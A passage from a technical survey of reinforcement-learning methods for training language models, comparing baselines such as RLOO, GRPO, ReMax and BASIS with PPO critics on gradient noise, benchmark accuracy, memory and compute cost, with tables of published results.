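These ratios are for single responses. Averaging over a batch of 256 divides them by 256, so the noise in RLOO's batch gradient still had about 65 times the squared length of the gradient itself. The signal is computed by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, so the small difference between RLOO and ReMax means little.

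The score-weighted baseline has a ratio 20% lower than RLOO's. With eight responses, a perfect forecast of the expected reward would remove only about 12.5%, but that limit doesn't apply to the score-weighted baseline, which targets $b^*$ instead. The result fits the earlier evidence that the length of the score vector matters in practice. However, the ratios come from separate training runs and are averaged over each run.

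GRPO's low ratio needs a further caveat because it compares the noise with GRPO's own average update, which GRPO's scaling biases. Larger steps may also explain part of GRPO's accuracy on GSM8K. The standard deviation of rewards of 0 and 1 is at most one half, so with groups of eight, GRPO's advantages are at least 1.75 times as large as RLOO's. Huang and colleagues used plain gradient descent, which, unlike Adam, doesn't cancel a change of scale.

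Lower noise did not always mean higher accuracy. GRPO had the lowest ratio of the four established methods and the lowest score on OlympiadBench.

### One response per prompt

Shrinkage needs at least two responses per prompt. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, looked for a better forecast with only one. Before training, their method samples several responses to each prompt from the starting model. For rewards of 0 and 1, it turns the measured success rate $p$ into

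$$\hat V=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

The method adds $1/\beta$ to each prompt's log-odds of success. With $1/\beta=1$, a success probability of 0.2 becomes 0.40 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.96. The method refits $\beta$ to the latest rewards at each step, so its forecasts rise as the policy improves.

It then corrects the forecasts using the rest of the batch. The baseline for prompt $i$ is

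$$b_i=\hat V_i\cdot\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\hat V_j r_j/\hat\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j\ne i}\hat V_j^2/\hat\sigma_j^2},\qquad \hat\sigma_j^2=\hat V_j(1-\hat V_j).$$

In this form of the formula, the batch supplies little more than one correction factor shared by all prompts. Nearly everything specific to a prompt comes from the responses sampled before training. If the starting model never solved a prompt in those samples, $\hat V$ is 0 and the method uses no baseline for that prompt.

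Gong and colleagues measured baseline errors on a partly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the average reward of 256 responses as the true value. Their baseline had 69% less error than the batch mean of REINFORCE++, and also less error than GRPO and RLOO with eight responses. The batch mean's error nearly doubled as the standard deviation of success rates across a batch's prompts rose from 0.21 to 0.31. The formula for $s$ predicts a similar increase, since $0.31^2/0.21^2\approx2.2$.

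The next experiment trained Qwen3-4B with 512 responses per step under three objectives, including GPG, which drops PPO's probability ratio, and GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. The table gives average percentage accuracy over seven mathematics tests.

| Objective | Group mean, 8 responses | No baseline | Batch mean | BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 19.2 | 43.1 | 47.3 |
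| GPG | 49.2 | 22.7 | 46.3 | 48.3 |
| GSPO | 50.2 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

The BASIS runs lasted 150 steps and the others 300. Under GRPO and GPG, BASIS's more accurate forecast still gave better results than the batch mean. Under GSPO, the batch mean finished 1.4 points ahead, though its longer training may explain the lead.

The column without a baseline shows how much the rest of the algorithm matters. Adding the batch mean gained about 24 points under GRPO and GPG, but less than 4 under GSPO. These collapses contrast with the results of *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where constant baselines did no harm, but each prompt had a group of responses and every update used fresh samples. How much noise training can tolerate evidently depends on the set-up.

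### A chat benchmark

Differences between critic-free baselines are again small when a reward model, instead of an automatic check, scores the responses. Hu and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model on 20,000 varied prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
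| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 greedy | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

The benchmark has 500 prompts, so a two-point gap could be due to chance. GRPO and RLOO generated four times as many responses per prompt as REINFORCE++, with no clear gain in score. This suggests that the batch mean was a good enough baseline here, but the runs also differ in scaling and in the form of the KL penalty.

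### The A/B example in one table

No published study seems to compare gradient variance across the greedy, running-average and batch-mean baselines. Zeng and colleagues left out running averages, and Huang and colleagues left out both running averages and the batch mean. The A/B example, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.2, does allow an exact comparison of mean squared advantages. The values below assume a large batch and no rescaling.

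| Baseline | Responses per prompt | Mean squared advantage | Multiple of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.55 | 4.4 |
| Greedy response, best case | 1, plus 1 greedy | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Greedy response, worst case | 1, plus 1 greedy | 0.85 | 6.8 |
| One running average for all prompts | 1 | 0.2475 | 2.0 |
| Running average for each prompt | 1 | 0.142 | 1.1 |
| Batch mean | 1 | 0.2475 | 2.0 |
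| Leave-one-out | 2 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 0.167 | 1.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 8 | 0.143 | 1.1 |
| Shrinkage | 2 | 0.187 | 1.5 |
| Shrinkage | 4 | 0.156 | 1.2 |
| Shrinkage | 8 | 0.141 | 1.1 |
| True expected reward | 1 | 0.125 | 1.0 |

For the running average kept for each prompt, the step size is 0.1 and the success rate is assumed to rise by 0.01 per visit. All values are per response, so they compare methods trained on the same total number of responses. They leave out the noise from sampling prompts, which is lower for methods that spread those responses over more prompts.

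The ranking depends on how much the two prompts' success rates differ. If both were 0.55, the batch mean would still give 0.2475, but that would now be the ideal value, and leave-one-out with eight responses would be 14% higher.

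## Memory and compute saved by dropping the critic

The variance comparisons don't account for the memory and time each baseline requires. A PPO critic takes up memory throughout training and adds time to every step. All the critic-free baselines save the same amount of memory because they remove the same network, but they save different amounts of time. Batch means and running averages take almost no time to compute, while ReMax generates a second response to use as its baseline. This was worthwhile for the short chat responses of 2023, but with long reasoning responses it can make ReMax slower than PPO.

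### The memory sum for a 7-billion-parameter model

Training usually runs in mixed precision, which means 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers for the optimiser's records. With Adam, each parameter of a trained network then takes 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for running averages of the gradient and of its square

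A frozen network needs only the 2-byte weights. If all four of PPO's models have 7 billion parameters, the totals in gigabytes are:

| Model | Bytes per parameter | PPO | Without a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 | 112 |
| Critic | 16 | 112 | 0 |
| Reference model | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | | 252 | 140 |

Dropping the critic saves 112 of 252 GB of memory, or 44%. With an automatic checker and no KL penalty, training needs neither frozen model, so dropping the critic saves 112 of 224 GB, or half.

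These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores on the forward pass for backpropagation. Li and colleagues included them in the 2024 version of the ReMax paper, estimating 45.6 GB per trained network for Llama-2-7B and eight responses of 512 tokens. With activations included, PPO needs 319 GB and ReMax 172 GB, a saving of 46%. (The parts they list add up to 1 GB less per trained network than the total they use, which doesn't change the percentage.) The "about 50%" in the 2023 version was a looser estimate that left out the frozen models.

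The 46% saving applies if the policy's and the critic's activations are in memory at the same time. If the code finishes updating the policy before it starts on the critic, PPO needs room for only one set, and the same calculation gives a saving of 37%. In the ReMax experiments, dropping the critic raised the largest batch that fits by about a third. The batch would have more than doubled if PPO needed two sets of activations for every response, which suggests that the updates ran more like the second case. However, another stage, such as generation, may have limited the batch size.

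Activations take up a larger share of memory as responses get longer. At the rate in the Llama-2 calculation, the activations for one response of 32,768 tokens would need about 365 GB, three times the critic's share in the table above. Training code avoids most of this with gradient checkpointing, which recomputes activations during backpropagation instead of storing them. Even so, *MetroRLHF* (Cui and Cheng, 2025) describes the memory needed for the policy update as prohibitive, especially for long responses, and dropping the critic does not reduce it.

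Li and colleagues also measured memory on GPT-2 (137 million parameters). PPO used about 37 GB and ReMax about 15 GB, a saving of 60%. A critic the size of the policy can't account for more than half of PPO's memory, so the two implementations must have differed in other ways too.

The replacements for the critic need hardly any memory. A batch mean is one number. A per-prompt running average needs a table, but at two 4-byte numbers per prompt, a table for a million prompts takes only 8 MB. ReMax needs to keep the greedy responses only until it has scored them.

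### Counting generations and backpropagations

Let $t_{\text{gen}}$ be the time to generate one response to every prompt in a batch, and $t_{\text{back}}$ the time for backpropagation and the optimiser update on one network. Li and colleagues estimate the time for a training step as

$$\text{PPO: } t_{\text{gen}}+2t_{\text{back}},\qquad \text{ReMax: } 2t_{\text{gen}}+t_{\text{back}}.$$

With a batch mean or a running average, a step takes $t_{\text{gen}}+t_{\text{back}}$, which is always less than with ReMax or PPO. ReMax is faster than PPO only if $t_{\text{gen}}<t_{\text{back}}$. The table gives the time per step in units of $t_{\text{back}}$.

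| Generation time ÷ backpropagation time | PPO | ReMax | Batch mean or running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

As generation gets slower, ReMax goes from taking half as long as PPO to taking twice as long. The time saved by using the batch mean instead of PPO also shrinks, from nearly half of the step to almost nothing.

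The formulas leave out scoring, which ReMax does twice, and count only one PPO pass over each batch. With $E$ passes, PPO takes $t_{\text{gen}}+2E\,t_{\text{back}}$, and the break-even point moves to $t_{\text{gen}}=(2E-1)\,t_{\text{back}}$. PPO made four passes in the GPT-2 experiment, where ReMax reached a similar reward 2.2 times as fast. Part of that speedup came from making fewer passes, which any method can do. Critic-free methods with a clipped objective, such as REINFORCE++, can also reuse their batches as PPO does.

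### The Llama-2 timings

Li and colleagues timed PPO and ReMax on Llama-2-7B with four 80 GB GPUs and samples of 512 tokens. PPO ran out of memory unless they offloaded the optimiser's state from the GPUs to the computer's main memory. ReMax ran with or without offloading. The table gives the largest batch that fitted, the seconds per step for all generations and all backpropagations, and the hours for one pass over the data.

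| Version and method | Offloading | Batch | Generation | Backpropagation | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, PPO | Yes | 120 | 5.1 | 52.9 | 6.0 |
| 2023, ReMax | Yes | 160 | 10.6 | 25.8 | 2.8 |
| 2023, ReMax | No | 104 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| 2024, PPO | Yes | 112 | 4.7 | 24.6 | 2.9 |
| 2024, ReMax | Yes | 152 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| 2024, ReMax | No | 96 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The 2023 runs used 45,000 samples and the 2024 runs used 33,000, on slightly different GPUs, so the two versions can be compared by speedup ratio but not by hours. With offloading for both methods, ReMax was 2.1 times as fast as PPO in the first version and 1.45 times as fast in the second. When only PPO used offloading, the ratios were 2.5 and 1.6.

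The 2023 speed-up of 2.1 times is the product of two factors. Each step took 36.4 seconds instead of 58.0, a factor of 1.6, and the larger batch reduced the number of steps by a factor of 1.33. A good part of the speed-up therefore came from the memory freed by dropping the critic.

In the last row of the table, ReMax was faster than PPO only because it fitted in the memory of four GPUs without offloading. ReMax needed 4.6 seconds for each of its two generations and 4.0 seconds for backpropagation, so it was already past the break-even point. If PPO had run on the same hardware without offloading, the formula gives 4.6 + 8.0 = 12.6 seconds per step, slightly less than ReMax's 13.2. A team with more GPUs would therefore lose ReMax's speed advantage. On the same figures, using a batch mean as the baseline would take 8.6 seconds per step, about a third less than ReMax.

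To reduce the compute needed for the second generation, Li and colleagues tried stopping the greedy response after 128 tokens instead of 256. The baseline is still valid with the shorter limit. Generation time fell from 9.2 to 6.8 seconds per step, and training took 1.4 hours instead of 1.8, with a similar final reward. A limit of 64 tokens made the results much worse.

This shortcut relies on the reward model giving half a response a score related to the score of the full response. In the paper's example, a complete description of Microsoft scored 0.55 and its first half scored 0.18. An automatic correctness check would usually find no answer in half a mathematical solution, because the final answer comes at the end. The greedy reward would then be 0 on most prompts, which is the same as having no baseline.

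### Why long responses change the balance

The 2023 paper says the second generation should still take little compute in larger models, because a forward pass is faster than a backward one. That is true of a single pass. By the usual estimate, a forward pass takes 2 arithmetic operations per parameter per token and a backward pass takes 4. Training a critic on a response therefore takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, while generating a greedy response of the same length takes about 2.

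Generation is slow because each token needs its own forward pass, which can't start until the previous one finishes, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. Each generation pass has to read the model's weights from memory to add a single token to each response. The GPU therefore spends much of its time moving data, and extra computing power does little to speed up one long response.

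*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Meituan paper on faster training systems, reports that generation takes 50% to 80% of the time for a training step. It also reports that the longest 1% of responses on reasoning tasks are more than ten times as long as the median. In synchronous training, every response must finish before the update starts, so most of the hardware sits idle until those few are done. SPO's simulated speed-up came from waiting for fewer slow responses. Greedy baselines add more responses that might run long, and greedy decoding is also prone to repeating itself until it reaches the length limit.

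If generation takes a fraction $f$ of a critic-free step, and a critic would double the time taken by the rest, then PPO takes $2-f$ times as long as the critic-free step and ReMax takes $1+f$ times as long. The two methods break even at $f = 1/2$, the bottom of the range that Hu and colleagues give, and ReMax is slower than PPO for any larger $f$.

### A greedy response that costs more than a critic

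One of the DORA tests trained Qwen2.5-32B on 64 GPUs. In the synchronous version, generation took 14.9 minutes, or 65% of each step. A step therefore lasted about 22.9 minutes, with 8.0 minutes for scoring and training. These figures allow a rough estimate for the other methods, assuming one sampled response per prompt:

| Method | Generation | Everything else | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean or running average | 14.9 | 8.0 | 22.9 |
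| PPO | 14.9 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
| ReMax | 29.8 | 8.0 | 37.8 |

ReMax takes 22% longer than PPO here. This comparison favours ReMax because it overestimates PPO's time, since a critic wouldn't repeat all the scoring. On 128 GPUs, generation took 73% of the synchronous step, and by the same calculation ReMax would be 36% slower than PPO. If generation took 80%, ReMax would be 50% slower, while replacing the critic with a batch mean would save only 17% of PPO's time.

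The estimate for ReMax is also pessimistic in assuming two separate rounds of generation. The code could generate sampled and greedy responses together. Since reading the weights takes much of the time, doubling the number of responses need not double the time, at least while the GPUs have spare memory. In the 64-GPU example, ReMax would be faster than PPO if the greedy responses added less than 54% to the generation time. With eight sampled responses per prompt, the increase would probably be well below that, because all eight would share one greedy response, which would add only an eighth to the number of responses.

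DORA trains asynchronously, so generation continues while the model trains, and long responses finish under the version of the policy that started them. On 64 GPUs this reduced the time each step spent waiting for generation from 14.9 to 1.8 minutes, and made the whole step 1.56 times as fast. In such a system, greedy responses share the generating GPUs with sampled ones. They add no time if those GPUs would otherwise be idle, but if generation is the bottleneck, they reduce the number of responses available for training. A critic adds work to training instead, so which of the two slows the system less depends on where there is spare capacity.

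### Low-rank adapters and shared networks

The memory calculation applies to a critic that is a separate, fully trained network as large as the policy. Some critic designs need less memory and compute, which weakens the case for dropping the critic.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a network's original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the network uses $W+BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Only these two matrices need gradients and optimiser state.

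*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) switches off adapters in both the policy and the critic to avoid loading extra models. Even with adapters, PPO normally loads four copies of the base model. Two are redundant, because switching off the policy's adapters recovers the reference model and switching off the critic's recovers the reward model. This change alone saved about 20% of the memory.

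The full method, Hydra-PPO, uses one base model for every role. The base model has one output layer that predicts tokens and another that predicts rewards, and separate sets of adapters turn it into the policy or the critic. A "joined" variant uses a single set of adapters for both. The table gives memory per GPU in gigabytes and time per response in seconds for Llama-7B. The totals include some memory outside the first two columns, and the inference time includes generation.

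| Method | Batch | Model memory | Activations | Total memory | Inference time | Update time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all weights (estimate) | 1 | 111.8 | 101.3 | 220 | – | – |
| PPO with adapters | 1 | 53.2 | 12.5 | 68.0 | 17.23 | 1.52 |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 | 52.8 | 71.1 | 4.88 | 1.59 |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 4 | 14.3 | 51.4 | 67.9 | 4.63 | 0.38 |

In Hydra-PPO, giving the critic its own adapters adds only 1.6 GB of model memory. The memory saved by avoiding duplicate models allowed a batch four times as large, which cut the total time per response by 65%.

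ReMax would offer little benefit when the critic takes so little compute. Updating the policy and critic together took 1.59 seconds per response, while inference took 4.88 seconds. If generation took up most of the inference time, producing ReMax's greedy response separately would have taken longer than both updates combined.

Too much sharing can hurt performance, though. When GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses on four datasets, Hydra-PPO had an average win rate of 55.5%, PPO with ordinary adapters 50.7%, and the joined variant 46.5%, which was below the 48.5% of the model it started from. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that training one set of adapters for two purposes made PPO less stable. On the smaller OPT-1.3B, PPO with ordinary adapters did best, so a small model may not have the capacity for a shared base.

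### Smaller critics

A critic can be smaller than the policy. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter critic for all its InstructGPT models, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, that critic needs 96 GB, while the largest policy needs 2,800 GB. Dropping the critic when training the largest policy would have saved about 3% of the memory, counting the frozen models as well.

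For a 7-billion-parameter policy, using a critic with 1 billion parameters instead of 7 billion reduces total memory from 252 to 156 GB, only 16 GB more than with no critic. Backpropagation through the smaller critic should also take about a seventh as long as through the policy. ReMax would then be faster than PPO only if generation took less than a seventh of the policy's backpropagation time, and none of the timings above comes close to that. This comparison covers only memory and time, not how well a small critic predicts rewards.

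### Reading the forecast from the policy itself

The critic that needs the least memory and compute so far has only a few thousand weights. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, which uses linear regression to predict the reward from the language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally for each token. The method builds on evidence that these vectors contain information about how hard a problem is and whether the model will solve it.

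In each training step, POISE does the following:

1. The policy samples two responses to every prompt.
2. During the forward pass that computes token probabilities, which the policy update needs anyway, the code records the hidden states at one layer.
3. For each response, it averages the hidden states over the last few tokens of the prompt and over the last few tokens of the reasoning. It adds three measures of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens.
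4. The regression turns these numbers into a predicted reward, and each response gets the prediction made from the *other* response as its baseline.
5. After computing the baselines, the code refits the regression on recent data, with the other response's reward as the target.

For Qwen3-4B, the regression has 5,123 inputs, so its memory and fitting time are negligible compared with those of a 4-billion-parameter critic. Both responses also contribute to the gradient, whereas ReMax generates its greedy response only to score it.

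The swap in step 4 keeps the baseline independent of the response being scored. Hidden states from late in a response can indicate whether it will succeed, so a baseline that uses them would cancel part of the signal. When Choi and colleagues removed the swap, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1% to 40.7%.

POISE samples only two responses per prompt because more would leave fewer prompts in the batch. Let $B$ be the total number of responses and $m$ the number per prompt. If $W$ is the average gradient variance within a prompt and $S$ the variance of the true gradient between prompts, the variance of the batch gradient is

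$$\mathcal V=\frac{W+mS}{B},$$

for a fixed baseline. The first term doesn't depend on $m$, but the second grows in proportion to it. Choi and colleagues checked this on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with the same precomputed baselines in both conditions. Eight responses per prompt gave noisier gradients than one, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains.

By this formula, one response per prompt would be even better, but POISE would then have to forecast from the prompt alone. That version scored 47.5% on the mathematics benchmarks, so the information in the second response helped more than the extra prompts did.

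In the main experiment, each method had the same computing time on six kinds of reasoning task. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

RLOO is the closest comparison because it used the same training settings and differed only in its baseline, which was the other response's reward. Using the regression's forecast as the baseline instead improved results by about 1.6 points on both models.

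Choi and colleagues also ran PPO with a critic as large as the policy, which they estimate roughly doubles memory use and the compute needed for optimisation. PPO scored 49.3% on the seven mathematics benchmarks, only 0.8 points below POISE, which does not train a second large network. PPO also had a lower overall average than POISE on the multi-domain tasks with both models.

In a separate test of forecasting alone, the regression had a smaller average error than a trained critic in 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each had only 4,096 training examples, very few for fitting billions of weights. The critic also received only the prompt, while the regression used a response as well. The largest model tested was GPT-OSS-120B. A fully trained critic of that size would need about 1,900 GB by the calculation at the start of this section, and Choi and colleagues had to train theirs with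 low-rank adapters because of memory limits.

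## What a critic provides that a single number per response cannot

The critic-free methods above give every token in a response the same advantage, apart from any KL penalty. A critic estimates the expected return after every token, so it can in principle distinguish the steps that helped from those that hurt. Whether this improves training depends on how accurate the estimates are and how much the advantage relies on them.

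### A solution with one wrong step

Suppose the policy solves 3(x + 2) − 4 = 14 with probability 0.6. In one attempt, it writes four steps, makes a mistake in the third and gets a reward of 0. The table shows the chance of success after each step, which an accurate critic would predict, and each step's advantage under three methods. For simplicity, each step counts as one token.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Whole-response advantage | Critic, λ = 0 | Critic, λ = 1 |
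|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 6 − 4 = 14 | 0.70 | −0.60 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| 3x + 2 = 14 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| 3x = 16 (wrong) | 0.05 | −0.60 | −0.75 | −0.80 |
| x = 16/3 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The whole-response advantage gives the same penalty to the two correct steps, the slip, and the last step, which correctly divides the wrong equation. At λ = 0, each step's advantage is the change in the critic's forecast, so nearly all of the penalty falls on the slip. The four advantages still add up to −0.60.

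At λ = 1, the critic keeps the penalty off only the last step. The first two steps get advantages of −0.60 and −0.70 because these depend on the final reward, and therefore on the later slip. Placing the penalty precisely requires λ below 1, so that the critic's forecasts partly replace the final reward.

The whole-response advantage is still correct on average. After the correct second step, the policy goes on to succeed four times in five, so that step gets 0.4 in 80% of samples and −0.6 in 20%. These values average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The accurate critic at λ = 0 gives the step 0.10 every time. The averages differ by the 0.10 that the first step had already added, which does not depend on how the policy writes the second step. Precise credit therefore reduces noise, and a larger batch can also reduce some of it.

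An inaccurate critic introduces bias through bootstrapping, which means using its forecasts in place of rewards. Suppose it predicts 0.85 after the third step despite the slip. At λ = 0, the slip then gets an advantage of +0.05 and the correct division gets −0.85. More samples do not help, because the critic makes the same error each time. At λ = 1, the slip gets −0.80 whatever the critic predicts after it.

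### How well a critic can compare steps

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested a PPO critic's predictions on competition mathematics. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B and estimated the true chance of success at each step of its solutions by sampling 256 continuations from that step.

The critic scored well on explained variance, the standard measure, accounting for 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards, but it did little better than chance for most of training when it had to pick the best of five possible next steps. At best, 65% of its forecasts were within 0.05 of the true value. A critic can probably get a high explained variance by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare two continuations of the same solution. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training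 data closely enough for the critic to rely on memory, while later steps are more varied.

Their method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy writes $K$ continuations, and their average reward is the forecast:

$$\hat V(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k,\qquad \hat A=\hat V(s_{\text{after}})-\hat V(s_{\text{before}}).$$

All tokens in a step share the advantage $\hat A$, and the last step uses the actual reward in place of $\hat V(s_{\text{after}})$. The continuations are used only for forecasts. The estimate is unbiased for any $K$ because its only error is sampling noise. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds the condition that feeding a partial solution back into the model must reproduce the state the model was in when it first wrote that partial solution.

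With $K=9$, VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and GSM8K, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The gap was wider on MATH, the harder set. VinePPO's training steps took up to twice as long as PPO's on the larger model and up to five times as long on the smaller one. It still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took on the larger model and a third on the smaller one.

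The PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated advantages, so the comparison is good evidence that accurate credit for each step helps, but not evidence for learned critics. PPO did best at λ = 1 in the hyperparameter search, which means its critic was more useful as a baseline than as a substitute for the reward.

VinePPO's sampling would be hard to scale to long responses. A solution with ten steps of equal length needs 90 continuations, which together have about as many tokens as 50 full responses. The experiments capped responses at 1,024 tokens, but reasoning models can write tens of thousands.

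### Repairing the critic for long reasoning

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, kept the learned critic and investigated why it fails on long chains of reasoning. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary PPO, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell, which they traced to two causes.

One problem is that PPO implementations often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's forecasts therefore rise as a response gets longer, so every token appears to improve the outcome. Each token is also credited with the false gains that come after it, so the earliest tokens get the most credit. The policy learns to favour early tokens and to stop sooner.

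The second cause is that the critic's training targets usually use λ = 0.95. A reward that arrives 100 tokens later then has a weight of $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions.

VC-PPO addresses each cause with one change. It first trains the critic for about 100 steps on final rewards from a frozen policy. Once the policy starts training, the critic's targets use λ = 1, while the policy's advantages use a lower λ. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on AIME problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

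| Method | λ for the policy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.90 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1.00 | 29.4 |

At λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, VC-PPO did worse than GRPO. Its lead over GRPO at lower λ came from using the critic's forecasts in place of the final reward. At λ = 0.99, a change in the forecast 1,000 tokens later has a weight of about 0.00004, so the final reward has almost no direct effect on the updates to early tokens in a long response.

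Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite, with reward falling steadily as λ decreased. Response length probably explains much of the difference. The final reward is a noisier signal for each token when thousands of later tokens also influence it, so bootstrapping avoids more noise in exchange for the bias it adds.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can be used to compute the advantage without adding bias. Their derivation shows this only for the forecast that the method subtracts. When λ is below 1, errors in the later forecasts still bias the gradient, as in the example of the overlooked slip.

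VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The two were nearly equal on graduate-level science questions (48.8% for VC-PPO and 49.4% for GRPO) and on programming contests (12.8% and 12.6%). Most of the training data was mathematics.

### VAPO against DAPO

A month later, another paper from the same ByteDance team extended these repairs. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, set λ according to the length $l$ of each response:

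$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

This gives 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. A token's advantage therefore depends mainly on forecasts over the next twentieth of the response. VAPO also samples 16 responses per prompt, adopts two techniques from DAPO, a critic-free variant of GRPO, and adds a loss that imitates correct responses.

VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 50 for DAPO and 5 for ordinary PPO. Three repeated runs peaked at 60 to 61. Yue and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

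| Component removed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Critic pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| λ that depends on length | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit (from DAPO) | 46 |
| Loss averaged over tokens (from DAPO) | 53 |
| Imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Several responses per prompt | 55 |

With all three repairs to its critic, VAPO beat the critic-free DAPO, but it scored lower than DAPO when any one repair was missing.

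The ten-point lead probably overstates the critic's contribution, because it shrinks to four points without the imitation loss, which is unrelated to the critic. The remaining four points could also have other causes, since no run removed only the critic. By the earlier memory estimate, a fully trained critic with 32 billion parameters needs about 512 GB.

The choice of λ mattered as much as having a critic. Yue and colleagues note that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an earlier project that trained a critic but used final rewards without bootstrapping, only matched GRPO and DAPO. This agrees with VC-PPO's result at λ = 1.

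In light of these results, PPO may have done worse than REINFORCE++-Baseline on tool use, REINFORCE in dialogue and Choi and colleagues' POISE method more because an ordinary critic is hard to train than because of a limit on what critics can do. Researchers are still trying to make critics easier to train. *TPPO* (2026) cites one method that trains the critic by classification instead of regression, and another that predicts one value for the whole response instead of one for each token.

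### Agents that act over many turns

Credit for individual steps seems to matter most for agents, which may take dozens of actions before they receive a reward. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models on ALFWorld's household tasks, with up to 50 turns per attempt, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with up to 15.

SAPO samples one attempt per task and has no separate critic. It reserves two vocabulary tokens that the policy never generates, and uses the rescaled difference between their logits as a value estimate. SAPO computes this estimate before every turn and applies generalised advantage estimation across turns, so all tokens in a turn share one advantage. A second estimate after each turn provides an extra training target. SAPO then normalises the advantages over the batch.

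The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds. PPO used a separate critic and also assigned credit by turn.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| ALFWorld, 14B | 83.8 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| WebShop, 14B | 77.2 | 84.8 | 84.4 |

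PPO and SAPO scored 7 to 22 points higher than GRPO, a much larger and more consistent gap than in the mathematics experiments. SAPO matched PPO while using 15% to 36% less memory and about 23% less time per training step.

The results support training on single attempts for agent tasks, provided that some method, not necessarily a critic, assigns credit to each turn. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts, reached about 87% and 91% on ALFWorld with the two smaller models. GraphGPO, another critic-free method that assigns credit more finely, reached 92.7% and 95.3%. On WebShop with the smallest model, GraphGPO scored 78.7%, well above PPO and SAPO.

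Using one network as both policy and critic proved delicate, as it had in the joined version of Hydra-PPO. When Liang and colleagues trained the forecasts on unscaled rewards of up to 10, success on ALFWorld fell to 80.5% and 85.7% with the two smaller models. They suspect that large forecasts disturb the logits the policy uses to generate text. Removing batch normalisation lowered the smallest model's score from 94.6% to 89.1% but made almost no difference for the 7-billion-parameter model.

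### Classical control tasks

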